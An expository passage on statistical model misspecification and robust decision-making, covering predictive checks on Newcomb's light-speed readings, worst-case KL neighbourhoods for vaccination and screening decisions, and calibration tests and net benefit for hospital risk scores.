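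The result can depend on the split. If an analyst randomly divides Newcomb's readings into two halves of 33, about one time in four −44 lands in the half used for fitting and −2 in the held-out half. The fitted curve then has a standard deviation of about 13.5, and its typical minimum for 33 readings is close to −2, so the check passes. In the other splits the check fails because the held-out minimum is far too low when −44 is held out, and too high when both outliers are in the fitting half.

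Splitting the data also requires parts that are independent of each other. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) study seismic tomography, which maps the speed of seismic waves underground from their arrival times at sensors, in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*. Measurements close together in space and time are strongly dependent, so a suitable held-out set is hard to construct. Calibration by simulation also takes a lot of computation there, because the analyst has to recompute the posterior for many artificial data sets, and each recomputation requires solving the wave-travel equation many times.

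### Calibrated checks still reject everything

Holding out data controls the rate of false alarms, but it does not answer Berkson's 1938 objection that a large enough sample leads to rejection. If a model puts 1% of timings below zero and the true share is 1.1%, a test at the 5% level needs about 38,000 held-out timings to reject the model half the time, the same number as for the shipments. Gelman also expects every model in his own work to fail a test given enough data.

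The p-value therefore has to be reported with the size of the discrepancy, in units that can be compared with a tolerance. For the timings, this would be a gap of 0.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval. If the whole interval lies inside the tolerance, the agent can keep using the model, however small the p-value is. Gelman and colleagues similarly recommend plotting the real and simulated quantities, because a plot shows their typical magnitudes as well as how often one exceeds the other.

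### Choosing the quantity

The test quantity should be one that affects the loss. Gelman and colleagues describe models, such as the log-normal, that an analyst might use to estimate a population total from a random sample. Some of these models reproduce the sample total poorly and give bad estimates of the population total, but can be excellent for estimating the median. An analyst should therefore test the total when budgeting for a whole population, but can ignore it when describing a typical member.

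A life insurance example shows how an overall measure can hide an error that matters. The model assumes that death rates rise with age, and rise faster at older ages. Two versions of a chi-square check on the 30 ages from 35 to 64 gave p-values of 10% and 6.3%, so the model passes both at the 5% level. But at the later ages, most simulated data sets contained more deaths than the insurer had recorded, probably because it had turned away older applicants in poor health. An insurer setting premiums for people over 60 would do better to test deaths in that age group directly.

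The quantity should also be one that the model was not fitted to match. *Posterior p values*, part of the manual for the statistical program Stan, recommends testing "something other than the fit of a parameter". A normal model will usually reproduce both the mean and the variance. A Poisson model, common for counts, has a single parameter that sets both, so it cannot match both if they differ in the data. The variance is therefore usually a better test of a Poisson model than of a normal one.

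These two rules can conflict. For someone averaging Newcomb's readings, the mean enters the loss directly, but the normal model reproduces it automatically. A p-value of 0.5 then correctly indicates that the model fits the mean of these readings, but it is no evidence that the next batch will have the same mean, which only new readings can test.

A related method for choosing among several candidate models is the focused information criterion, which Gerda Claeskens and Nils Hjort introduced in 2003. The analyst first chooses the quantity of interest, called the focus. The criterion then estimates the mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) of each model's estimate of the focus and selects the model with the smallest. The best model for the mean reading may differ from the best one for the chance of a reading below zero. Because the criterion only compares the candidates, the model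 it selects may still be too inaccurate to act on.

### Finding the part that fails

Checking only hand-picked quantities misses errors that nobody thought of. For example, the symmetry check on Newcomb's readings examines the middle of the data but misses that the fitted curve is twice as wide as it should be there. Gelman and colleagues recommend adding some standard checks of overall fit to those chosen for the problem. Recent methods are designed to locate errors without a hand-picked quantity.

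Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, rewrite a model as a function of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, then infer those numbers from the data. If the model is correct, the inferred numbers are independent and uniform, apart from errors in computing the posterior. For a normal curve, each reading's number is the share of the curve below it. With Newcomb's mean and standard deviation, the numbers for the 64 ordinary readings all fall between 0.17 and 0.90. If the model were correct, about eleven of the 66 numbers would fall below 0.17 and six or seven above 0.90, but only two fall below and none above. The check therefore reveals both the outliers and the curve's excessive width.

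Wang's method applies to models that turn random noise into observations, including simulators for which the probability of the data can't be written down. It fits the model's parameters to half of the data, keeping the assumed distribution of the noise fixed. It then runs a small set of representative noise values through the fitted model to produce typical observations, and assigns each held-out observation to the nearest of these. If the model is right, the share of held-out data assigned to each typical observation should match the share the model predicts. A share that is too large or too small points to the part of the noise distribution that is wrong. The method fits the parameters without using this comparison, because they could otherwise shift to hide the error that the check is meant to expose.

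Liu and colleagues generate the alternative models automatically. They replace the single true parameter value with a mixture of values, fitted to predict the data as well as possible. If the original model is correct, the mixture should shrink towards one value as data accumulate, as the ordinary posterior does, but if the model is wrong, the mixture usually stays spread out. In their seismic case study, comparing the mixture with the posterior by eye distinguished a correct model from ones with the sensors in the wrong places.

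These methods answer part of the objection, but each still misses some errors. Wang's comparison cannot detect an error that leaves the share of data around every typical observation unchanged. Liu and colleagues' method reveals an error only if mixing parameter values would improve the predictions. Wang's final step is also a Pearson chi-square test on the held-out counts, so in large samples it can reject a model over errors too small to matter.

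A designer can reasonably use both broad and targeted checks. A broad check can prompt a person to examine the model from time to time, while the agent defers only when a targeted quantity exceeds its tolerance. If the person finds an error that affects the loss, the designer can add a quantity for it. Gelman and colleagues see no need to adjust for the number of quantities when an analyst is exploring a model's fit. The number does matter for automatic alarms, because false alarms add up across checks as they do across repeated batches of shipments. Targeted checks on rare extremes also tend to have low power, which is a serious problem for bank trading desks.

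Newcomb's data also contain an error that none of these checks could detect. R Documentation's *Simon Newcomb's Measurements for the Speed of Light* gives the currently accepted speed as 33.0 on the scale of his readings. The normal model's 95% interval for the mean is 23.6 to 28.9, or 26.5 to 29.0 without the two outliers. Something shifted the readings as a group, and fitting a model to them includes that shift in the estimated mean. This was the most important error in the data for a physicist who wanted the speed of light, and finding it required measurements made in other ways.

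## Vaccination and cancer screening: which model errors would change the choice

The checks on Newcomb's readings relied on an analyst to pick the feature that mattered, which may not be obvious in a model with dozens of parameters. Watson and Holmes (2016), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, instead look for the change to the model that would most increase the expected loss of a given decision. They then measure how large the change must be before another action becomes preferable.

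In their opening example, a statistician fits a normal curve to data from an exponential distribution. Suppose the data are waiting times that average one hour. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so with plenty of data the fitted curve has a mean and a standard deviation of one hour. Someone who needs only the average wait can use the curve safely. But 39% of waits last less than half an hour, while the curve puts only 15% between zero and half an hour. About 1.8% of waits last more than four hours, roughly 14 times the share under the curve. The true distribution is 0.42 nats from the model whichever of these figures someone needs, so the distance alone does not show whether the error matters.

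Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, agrees that misspecification depends on context and gives a subtler case. The best prediction is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. When an analyst fits a regression model with normal errors of a fixed variance, a smaller KL divergence from the truth always means a smaller expected squared error. More data therefore tends to lead to the model's best squared-error predictions, even if the errors are not normal. This is not guaranteed for absolute error. For the waiting times, the normal curve has its median at one hour, but the true median is about 42 minutes. Predicting one hour makes the average absolute error 6% larger than predicting the true median would.

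### Finding the worst case

Watson and Holmes define a neighbourhood of all distributions within a KL divergence *C* of the model. They take the average in the divergence under the alternative distribution, whereas Liu and Lindsay took it under the model. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already used such neighbourhoods in macroeconomics.

For each action, the task is to find the distribution in the neighbourhood with the highest expected loss. Call the model *m*, the alternative *p* and the loss *L*. The standard approach to a maximum under a constraint is to choose a positive number *λ* and maximise

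*λ*E*ₚ*[*L*] − KL(*p*, *m*),

where E*ₚ* is the average under *p*. The divergence is the average under *p* of log(*p*/*m*), so the whole expression is the average under *p* of log(*m*e^(*λL*)/*p*). Now let *Z* be the average of e^(*λL*) under the model, and define a new distribution

*w* = *m*e^(*λL*)/*Z*.

The expression then equals log *Z* − KL(*p*, *w*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the expression is largest when *p* = *w*.

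The worst distribution is therefore the model with each outcome reweighted by exp(*λ* × loss). Costly outcomes become more likely and cheap ones less likely. At *λ* = 0 nothing changes, and as *λ* grows the distribution moves away from the model, to a distance of

*C* = *λ*E*w*[*L*] − log *Z*.

An analyst who has simulated 10,000 outcomes from the model can compute this without refitting the model, by multiplying the weight of each outcome by exp(*λL*) and rescaling the weights. The analyst then raises *C* until another action has the lower worst-case loss. That value of *C* is the decision's tolerance for model error.

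Reweighting cannot add an outcome that the model rules out. If the model leaves out the possibility that a faulty part starts a fire, no value of *C* will add it. The loss also needs an upper limit, because otherwise *Z* can be infinite. Watson and Holmes consider such a limit reasonable for almost all applied problems.

### The tolerance for shipments

In the shipment example, reweighting leaves the cost of asking at 5 but multiplies the odds of a fault by e^(100*λ*), because approving a faulty shipment costs 100. When that factor reaches 5.2, the fault rate has risen from the model's 1% to 5%, where the choice changes. The distance from the model is then

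0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.041 nats.

The tolerance shrinks quickly as the damage from a faulty shipment grows. The right-hand column shows about how many shipments a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would need to detect an error of that size half the time.

| Damage from a faulty shipment | Fault rate at which the choice changes | Tolerance in nats | Shipments needed to detect it |
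|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.041 | 50 |
| 200 | 2.5% | 0.0080 | 240 |
| 300 | 1.67% | 0.0019 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 1.25% | 0.00029 | 6,600 |
| 500 | 1% | 0 | – |

If the damage is 500, approving and asking have the same expected loss under the model, so any rise in the fault rate makes asking better. Above 500, the agent should ask even if the model is exactly right.

With 100,000 observations, a 5% test rejects the model half the time if the fault rate is 1.06%, which is about 0.00002 nats from the model. This distance is about 2,000 times smaller than the tolerance at a damage of 100 and about 100 times smaller than the tolerance at 300. The actual fault rate of 1.1% is 0.00005 nats from the model, so it changes the choice only in the last row.

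### A vaccination programme

Watson and Holmes took their first, fictitious application from a 2011 health economics paper by Gianluca Baio and Philip Dawid. A health service has to decide whether to fund widespread vaccination against an infectious disease or keep the status quo, in which patients visit their doctor and take over-the-counter drugs. The model has 28 parameters and allows for uncertainty about the vaccine's efficacy and coverage, visits to the doctor, complications, hospital stays and deaths. The loss combines money with health, valuing a year of life in full health at £21,000.

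Under the model, the status quo had a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses varied more. When Watson and Holmes compared worst cases, vaccination became the better choice at a very small value of *C*.

The variance explains why. They show that as *λ* rises from zero, the worst-case expected loss at first rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. For small *C* it follows that

worst-case loss ≈ mean + standard deviation × √(2*C*).

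Two actions therefore tie when *C* is about ½(*m*/*s*)², where *m* is the gap between their means and *s* is the gap between their standard deviations. If *m* is a hundredth of *s*, the tolerance is 0.00005 nats. An error as small as the difference between fault rates of 1% and 1.1% could then change the choice.

Watson and Holmes then tried random errors instead of the worst-case error. They gave the simulated outcomes random weights that were equal on average, recomputed both expected losses, and counted how often each action had the lower one. A parameter *α* controls how far the weights vary from equal, with smaller values allowing larger errors. Even at small values of *α*, the status quo was still more likely to have the lower expected loss. They conclude that the choice is stable when errors are as likely to help an action as to hurt it, and that whether to trust the model depends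 on the context.

The shipments show how the two analyses can differ. With *α* = 100, the random fault rates average 1%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Asking is the better choice in 0.6% of the random models at a damage of 100, and in 19% at a damage of 300. A designer who doesn't know whether the model overstates or understates faults might accept a risk of 19%. For a designer with reason to suspect that it understates them, the worst case is the better guide, because it assumes only errors in that direction.

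### Breast-cancer screening

The second application used data from the HIP study, an early trial of breast-cancer screening. The decision is when to start screening healthy women and how often to screen them. In the model, a woman starts healthy, may develop a tumour without symptoms, and may later develop symptoms, unless she dies first. The chance that a screen misses a tumour depends on her age. A cancer that reaches the symptomatic stage because screening missed it or began too late is counted as being as bad as 1,000 screens.

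Watson and Holmes considered starting ages from 55 to 69 and intervals from 9 to 24 months, and examined the six best schedules closely. The schedule with the lowest expected loss started screening at age 59 and repeated it every 15 months. Most women in the simulation never developed the disease, so they added only the cost of their screens to the loss. About 10% of outcomes accounted for most of the expected loss.

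The choice was sensitive to small model errors. A very small value of *C* was enough to make starting at 55 better than starting at 59. Under random reweighting, the schedule originally ranked first was the most likely to be best only when the random models stayed very close to the fitted one. Otherwise, the schedule most likely to be best was starting at 59 and screening every 18 months, which had originally ranked last of the six.

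But similar schedules have almost the same expected loss, so picking the wrong one does little harm. Watson and Holmes use a distinction from Joseph Kadane and Cidambi Srinivasan. A problem is decision robust if small errors in the model leave the best action unchanged, and loss robust if they leave the expected loss of the chosen action roughly unchanged. The screening problem is loss robust but not decision robust.

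An agent that defers whenever a small model error could change its preferred action will defer most readily when its options are nearly equal, which is when a mistake adds the least loss. A better tolerance is the distance at which the worst-case excess loss becomes large enough to matter. Watson and Holmes provide a way to compute this distance, since they also reweight outcomes by the difference between two actions' losses. If the designer of the shipment agent accepts an excess loss of up to 1 per shipment, then at a damage of 100 the limit on the fault rate rises from 5% to 6%, and the tolerance rises from 0.041 to 0.059 nats. At a damage of 500, accepting an excess loss of 0.5 would be enough to let the agent act at the true rate of 1.1%.

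### Objections to the neighbourhood

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, find the method sensible for choosing among a finite number of actions, but doubt that it extends to a continuum. When the action is an estimate, it can be any number, and each number has its own worst distribution. They can see the point of using a separate worst distribution to judge one proposed action, but find it hard to interpret when the analyst is comparing a continuum of actions. The objection is weaker when an agent is deciding whether to defer, because it can first settle on its preferred action and then compare that action with asking.

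They also object that KL neighbourhoods are too abstract for anyone to choose a radius by intuition, and would rather set limits on a quantity of interest where possible. This is clearly better for the shipments, because a warehouse manager would understand "a fault rate of 5%" but not "0.041 nats", although both describe the same limit. The KL distance is more useful in a problem like the vaccination programme, where no single rate determines the choice.

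Their most serious objection is that the method can give a false impression of robustness. If the neighbourhood surrounds a parameter's posterior distribution, and a large data set has made that posterior very narrow, a fixed radius covers only a tiny range of parameter values. The best estimate hardly changes within that neighbourhood, even if the model is badly wrong.

Newcomb's readings, for example, have a mean of 26.2 and a standard error of about 1.3. A radius of half a nat lets the posterior mean shift by one standard error. The accepted value of 33.0 is more than five standard errors away, or about 13 nats. If Newcomb had taken a hundred times as many readings with the same offset, his estimate would have looked far more secure but been no more accurate, and the accepted value would have been about 1,300 nats away.

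The shipment calculation avoids this because its neighbourhood surrounds the outcome of the next shipment, which stays uncertain no matter how much data the agent has. If the neighbourhood had surrounded the posterior for the fault rate instead, a rate of 5% would have been about 8,000 nats away after 100,000 shipments. A designer should therefore apply the method to the outcome that determines the loss.

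Grünwald accepts the worst-case approach for simple losses such as those in the vaccination example, but Watson and Holmes also apply it to losses that depend on data already observed. Grünwald sees no reason to guard against the worst case for those data, because the analyst already knows them. He also points out that when Watson and Holmes estimate a median, they switch from the worst distribution in the neighbourhood to the best without properly explaining why.

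The loss may also be wrong. Robert and Rousseau recall an argument by the statistician Herman Rubin that Bayesian decisions depend only on the product of prior, likelihood and loss, so an analyst should check all three for errors. Watson and Holmes acknowledge that they treat the loss as known. In the screening example, they took the ratio of 1,000 screens to one cancer from earlier work and did not try to justify it, although the best schedule depends heavily on it. For the shipments, raising the damage from 100 to 300 cuts the tolerance by a factor of 22, so a designer who is that unsure of the damage doesn't know the tolerance well either.

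### Choosing the radius

A tolerance of 0.041 nats is useful only if someone can judge whether the model's error might be that large. Watson and Holmes regard this as an open problem. One of their suggestions is to stop raising *C* when 99% of the weight falls on 1% of the simulated outcomes. For the shipments, that would mean a fault rate of 99%, which is 4.5 nats away, so it works only as an outer limit. They also mention Robert McCulloch's 1989 proposal to express distances in terms of a two-outcome distribution, such as a coin toss. On that scale, 0.041 nats is the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 64% of the time, and 0.0019 nats corresponds to 53%. The coin comparison makes the unit easier to picture, but Watson and Holmes doubt that it carries over to continuous distributions.

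Hansen and Sargent proposed a more systematic way to set the radius, which Watson and Holmes describe briefly. It is based on how hard it would be to tell the alternatives from the model with the available data. The analyst imagines using a likelihood-ratio test to choose between the model and an alternative, and calls the probability of choosing the wrong one the detection error probability. The analyst then decides what probability is plausible and uses simulation to find the corresponding radius.

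With 1,000 shipments, a choice between fault rates of 1% and 2% is wrong about 9% of the time. If the designer accepts this error rate, the radius is 0.0039 nats. At a damage of 300, the choice changes at a fault rate of 1.67%, which is inside this radius, so a cautious agent would ask. With 100,000 shipments, the same error rate gives a radius of about 0.000035 nats, which extends only to a fault rate of 1.08%, so the agent would approve.

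This is sensible if the only uncertainty is about the value of a stable fault rate, because more data reduces that uncertainty. It fails when the model's assumptions are wrong. Suppose all 100,000 shipments came from one supplier with a fault rate of 1%, and the agent applies the model to another supplier whose rate is 2%. The radius has shrunk to 0.000035 nats, but the error is still 0.0039 nats, more than 100 times as large. The agent will approve shipments that it should ask about, so it is less safe than it was with 1,000 observations.

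As in Berkson's paradox, the smallest detectable divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. A radius based on detectability allows for undetected differences between the model and the process that produced the data, but the designer also has to allow for differences between that process and the next case.

That allowance has to come from other evidence, such as the known flaws that particle physicists list for their simulators, or the errors of earlier models when applied to new suppliers. The designer can directly compare this evidence with the decision's tolerance. If fault rates at new suppliers have never exceeded 3%, the agent can act at a damage of 100 but not at 300.

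In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) treat doubt about which model is right separately from the possibility that all the models are wrong. They represent the doubt by a probability distribution over models, and convert it into a set of models whose size depends on how cautious the decision-maker is. They prove that this set shrinks as the data single out one model, provided that small changes in the parameters make only small changes in the predictions. They use a KL neighbourhood to allow for all the models being wrong.

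### Decision theory for models known to be wrong

Another approach replaces the fixed radius with a penalty. The decision-maker considers every distribution but discounts those far from the model. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule of this kind from axioms about rational preference. Their decision-maker has a set *Q* of models with some scientific motivation, such as competing climate models, and fears that none of them is correct. In terms of losses, the rule is to choose the action that minimises

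max over *p* of { E*ₚ*[*L*] − min over *q* in *Q* of *c*(*p*, *q*) },

where *c*(*p*, *q*) is a penalty that is zero only if *p* and *q* are the same.

They distinguish what the decision-maker firmly believes from what the decision-maker does. One action is firmly better than another only if it does better under every model in *Q*, after allowing for errors in each. Often neither action is firmly better, but the decision-maker still has to choose. An axiom they call caution favours a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is firmly better. They prove that preferences satisfy this and their other axioms exactly when those preferences follow the rule above. If the penalty is infinite outside *Q*, the rule reduces to preparing for the worst model in *Q*. They describe such a decision-maker as neutral towards misspecification, because the only doubt is which model in *Q*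 is right.

The most convenient penalty is the KL divergence, in nats, multiplied by a constant *κ*. The worst-case value of an action is then *κ* log E*q*[e^(*L*/*κ*)] for a single model *q*, by the same reweighting argument as before, with *κ* in place of 1/*λ*. For the shipments at a damage of 100, the agent should approve if *κ* is above about 36 and ask if it is below. If the designer also takes a model with a fault rate of 2% seriously, this threshold rises to about 59. At a damage of 300, with only the original model, the threshold is about 312. The axioms guarantee that an agent with a given *κ* will choose consistently, but they don't determine *κ*, which expresses how much the decision-maker fears misspecification.

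Two papers from 2026 show that in some problems the best decision does not depend on how much misspecification it guards against. In *You've Got to Be Efficient*, Adusumilli (2026) considers a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. The regulator has no settled prior for the drug's effect and does not know how well the trial represents the country. Adusumilli shows that guarding against both problems is equivalent to guarding against the worst prior alone, with the loss *L* replaced by e^(*L*/*κ*). In large samples, the best rule is therefore the same as if the model were correct. The regulator should approve the drug if its estimated effect is positive, and an estimator that is efficient under the model remains optimal for any radius.

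The proof assumes independent observations under the reference model, probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters, and, for estimation, a bounded loss that is symmetric around the truth. Intuitively, unrestricted errors can push the estimate in either direction, so adjusting it one way only exposes the decision-maker to errors in the other.

Adusumilli contrasts this with theories of local misspecification, in which the model's error shrinks as data accumulate and appears as a bias in the limiting normal distribution. Here the normal distribution itself can be wrong. But the radius applies to the whole data set, and KL divergences add up over independent observations. If every patient's outcome reflects the same difference between Pennsylvania and the rest of the country, the total grows in proportion to the number of patients and eventually exceeds any fixed radius. The theorem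 is therefore less reassuring about a constant bias in a very large trial than the phrase "whatever the radius" suggests.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) lets a researcher trust some parts of a model more than others. In the paper's example, two teams run a trial, and the researcher has more confidence in one of them. The researcher considers only distributions in which certain averages from the trusted team's data match the model, and applies a KL penalty to other departures from the model. The paper assumes that the quantity of interest, such as the average effect of a treatment, has a true value even if the model is wrong.

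Andrews and colleagues prove a lower bound on the worst-case risk in large samples for convex losses, and construct estimators that reach it. With squared error, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate is optimal if the researcher imposes no constraints, as in Adusumilli's result, or constrains only the means of the trusted averages. If the researcher also constrains higher moments, such as their variances, the best estimator adjusts the maximum likelihood estimate using those averages. Economists often discard much of the information in their data because they distrust the full model. Andrews and colleagues conclude that this is a mistake unless the economists' fear of misspecification is extreme.

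Neither result removes the need to set a tolerance for deferring, because each identifies only the best rule among those that rely on the data, and even that rule can have a high worst-case loss. In Adusumilli's problem, errors in the estimated effect affect both approving and rejecting the drug. Asking about a shipment, by contrast, costs 5 whatever the model gets wrong, so errors count only against approving, and the choice between asking and approving does depend on the price.

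## Hospital risk scores: from tests of calibration to the value of decisions

The vaccination programme and the screening schedule each had one decision-maker and one loss. A hospital risk score, such as a patient's estimated chance of dying in intensive care, has many users, who may apply it to different decisions. The databases behind these scores are also so large that tests of fit can reject a score over a tiny error.

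### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

A score is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens. Of the patients given a risk of 10%, about 10% should have the event. Few patients share exactly the same predicted risk, so the usual test, which David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published in 1980, sorts patients by predicted risk and divides them into *g* groups, normally ten. It then compares the number of events in each group with the number predicted. Stat-Ease's *Hosmer-Lemeshow Chi-Squared Test* gives the statistic as

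*HL* = sum over groups of (*O* − *nπ*)² / (*nπ*(1 − *π*)),

where a group has *n* patients, *O* events and an average predicted risk of *π*. This is Pearson's chi-square statistic with two cells, event and no event, for each group. If the score is right, the statistic has *g* − 2 degrees of freedom on the data used to fit the score and *g* on new data, according to the software documentation *Modified Hosmer-Lemeshow Test for Large Samples*. The degrees of freedom are also the statistic's average value for a correct score. With ten groups, the critical value at the 5% level is 15.5 on the original data and 18.3 on new data.

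*Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models* (Lemeshow, 2018) applies the test to 200 intensive-care patients. In the highest-risk group, the model predicted 16.1 deaths among 20 patients, and 17 died. The test statistic over all ten groups was 4.00 (p = 0.86). But with only 20 patients in a group, the test would miss many errors that matter.

In large databases, a calibration test can reject a model for a very small error. Kramer and Zimmerman (2007), in *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care*, simulated patients whose risk of death depended on 23 variables, and made the observed mortality differ from the predicted mortality by 0.4%. They ran 1,000 simulations at each sample size. At the 5% level, the test rejected 10% of the models with 5,000 patients, 34% with 10,000 and 100% with 50,000. When observed and predicted mortality agreed, sample size did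 not affect the rejection rate. The two smaller sizes were typical of the data behind older intensive-care scores and the largest was typical of newer ones, so an error that the test usually missed in older scores would cause newer ones to fail.

Kramer and Zimmerman still recommend running the test, but considering the result alongside the sample size and the observed and predicted risks in each tenth of the patients. *External validation of prognostic models for critically ill patients* advises against using significance tests for this purpose and recommends correcting the misfit instead.

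### Repairs for large samples

Prabasaj Paul, Michael Pennell and Lemeshow proposed in 2013 to weaken the test as the sample grows, by using more groups. For *n* patients, the core of their rule is

*g* = 2 + 8(*n*/1000)²,

which gives 10 groups for 1,000 patients, 34 for 2,000 and 130 for 4,000. The signal in a chi-square statistic grows in proportion to *n*, while its random scatter grows with the square root of the degrees of freedom. Making *g* − 2 proportional to *n*² keeps the ratio of signal to scatter constant. The power therefore stays roughly where it was for ten groups and 1,000 patients.

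This repair soon leaves too few patients in each group. At 25,000 patients, the formula gives about 5,000 groups of five. The full rule also limits the number of groups to half the number of events. If 10% of patients die, that limit applies above about 6,200 patients, and the test's power starts to rise again. *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets* (Yu, Xu and Zhu, 2017) reports simulations in which the method performs poorly for some models. The repair's aim is also questionable, because a hospital with 4,000 records gets a test that is hardly better at finding a serious error than it would be with 1,000.

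The number of groups can also change the result. Lemeshow tested one intensive-care model on the same 4,212 patients 15 times, each time with a different number of groups. The p-value was 0.16 with 10 groups, 0.02 with 50 and 0.79 with 110.

Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, fix the size of the acceptable error instead of the power. They divide the signal *λ* by the sample size and take the square root:

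*ε* = √(*λ*/*n*).

This is the *D* of the shipment calculation, the distance between truth and model. If the groups are equal in size, *ε* is roughly the typical gap between predicted and actual risk, measured in standard deviations of one patient's outcome. The modified test rejects a model only if there is good evidence that *ε* exceeds a tolerance *ε*₀. In the software's example, with 500,000 simulated patients, the model leaves out a slight interaction between two variables. The ordinary test rejects this model, but the modified test does not.

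By default, *ε*₀ is the error expected of a model that just fails the ordinary test, with a p-value of 0.05, on a million patients. For ten groups on the original data, this is √((15.5 − 8)/1,000,000), or about 0.0027. The outcome of a patient with a 10% risk has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the tolerance at that risk is about 0.08 percentage points. Few doctors would treat a patient differently if the risk were 10.1% instead of 10%. On the same scale, the shipment model's error is 0.010, more than three times the tolerance, so with enough data the modified test would reject that model too. The default is based on a round number of patients, not on how the model's errors affect them, but an analyst can choose another *ε*₀.

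Liu and Fernández (2020), in *Discussion on "Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models"*, extend the method to outcomes with several ordered categories, such as a pain scale. In their simulations of slightly wrong models, the ordinary test at the 5% level rejected up to 71.5% of the time with a million observations, while the modified test never rejected at any sample size. An error in the formula is a likelier explanation than the one they suggest, that the modified test is more conservative for such outcomes. A model exactly at the tolerance fails the ordinary test about half the time on a million observations, so one that fails 71.5% of the time must be beyond the tolerance, and the modified test should reject it more than 5% of the time. Their printed formula sets the signal at the tolerance to *ε*₀*n*, but by definition it is *ε*₀²*n*. The printed value is about 300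 times too large, which would make rejection almost impossible.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted to evaluate scores by their clinical consequences, using only the data on which an analyst tests them. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease gains *P*, and treating one who does not loses *L*. As Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, explain, treatment is worthwhile when the risk exceeds the threshold

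*t* = *L*/(*L* + *P*).

For the shipments, *t* is the 5% fault rate at which asking becomes the better choice.

The odds at the threshold, *t*/(1 − *t*), equal *L*/*P*, the harm of one false positive relative to the benefit of one true positive. Net benefit uses these odds as a weight:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / number of patients.

At a threshold of 20%, the benefit of one true positive equals the harm of four false positives. In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) explain this in a doctor's terms as doing no more than five biopsies to find one cancer. A decision curve plots a score's net benefit across a range of thresholds, next to the curves for treating everyone and for treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

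Suppose a score predicts twice the actual risk for every patient. It assigns 6% to 700 patients whose actual risk is 3%, and 30% to 300 patients whose actual risk is 15%. Of the 1,000 patients, 66 have the event. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients, before and after correcting the predictions to 3% and 15%.

| Treatment threshold | Patients treated under the score | Net benefit of the score | Net benefit of the corrected score | Better of treating everyone or nobody |
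|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 16.8 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| 10% | 300 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 20% | 300 | −18.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At thresholds of 10% and 40%, the miscalibration does no harm, because doctors would treat the same patients with the corrected score. At 20%, using the score is worse than treating nobody. Doctors treat 300 patients, of whom 45 benefit and 255 do not, so the net benefit is 45 − 255/4 = −18.8, compared with 0 for treating nobody. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic for the two groups is 43 at every threshold, above the critical value of 6.0.

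Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the net benefit in a form that is easier to check:

net benefit = *s*(*r* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

where *s* is the share of patients at or above the threshold and *r* is the event rate among them. A score therefore beats treating nobody exactly when *r* exceeds *t*. It beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the remaining patients is below *t*. For an agent that asks a person about risky cases, this means that the fault rate should be above the threshold among the cases it hands over and below it among those it handles alone.

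A risk score can beat the defaults and still provide much less benefit than it would if corrected. At a threshold of 5%, the score in the table has the same net benefit as treating everyone, but correcting it would nearly double that benefit. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) argue that this lost benefit should also count as harm, and that investigators should consider recalibrating whenever it would meaningfully improve the result.

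### Which errors do harm

Van Calster and Vickers simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate (1%, 20% or 70%) and discrimination, which is how well the score separates patients who have the event from those who do not. They distorted the correct risks in four ways and called a distorted score harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating nobody.

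| Error in the score | Where it can be harmful |
|---|---|
| Risks too high | Thresholds above the event rate |
| Risks too low | Thresholds below the event rate |
| Risks too extreme (overfitting) | Thresholds on either side |
| Risks too close to the average (underfitting) | Never |

Hoessly's condition explains the pattern. If the threshold is above the event rate and the predicted risks are too high, doctors will treat some patients whose actual risk is below the threshold, which can pull the event rate among treated patients below the threshold too. An underfitted score avoids this problem because when it puts a patient above such a threshold, the patient's actual risk is even higher. Underfitting still reduces the net benefit, since doctors treat too few patients when the threshold is high and too many when it is low.

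All four errors did less damage when the score discriminated well and when the threshold was close to the event rate. The shipments' overall fault rate is well below the threshold, so a model that predicts a separate rate for each supplier could do worse than approving everything only if it overestimated some suppliers' rates.

Van Calster and Vickers also tested a model that predicts whether the lymph nodes remaining after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery brings no benefit. They developed it on 150 Norwegian patients, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where the share was 27% and the predictions were too extreme. For thresholds up to 15%, the model did worse than assuming that everyone's tissue was benign, and between 65% and 90% it did worse than assuming that nobody's was. After recalibration it no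 longer did worse than these assumptions, but they recalibrated and evaluated it on the same Indiana patients, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

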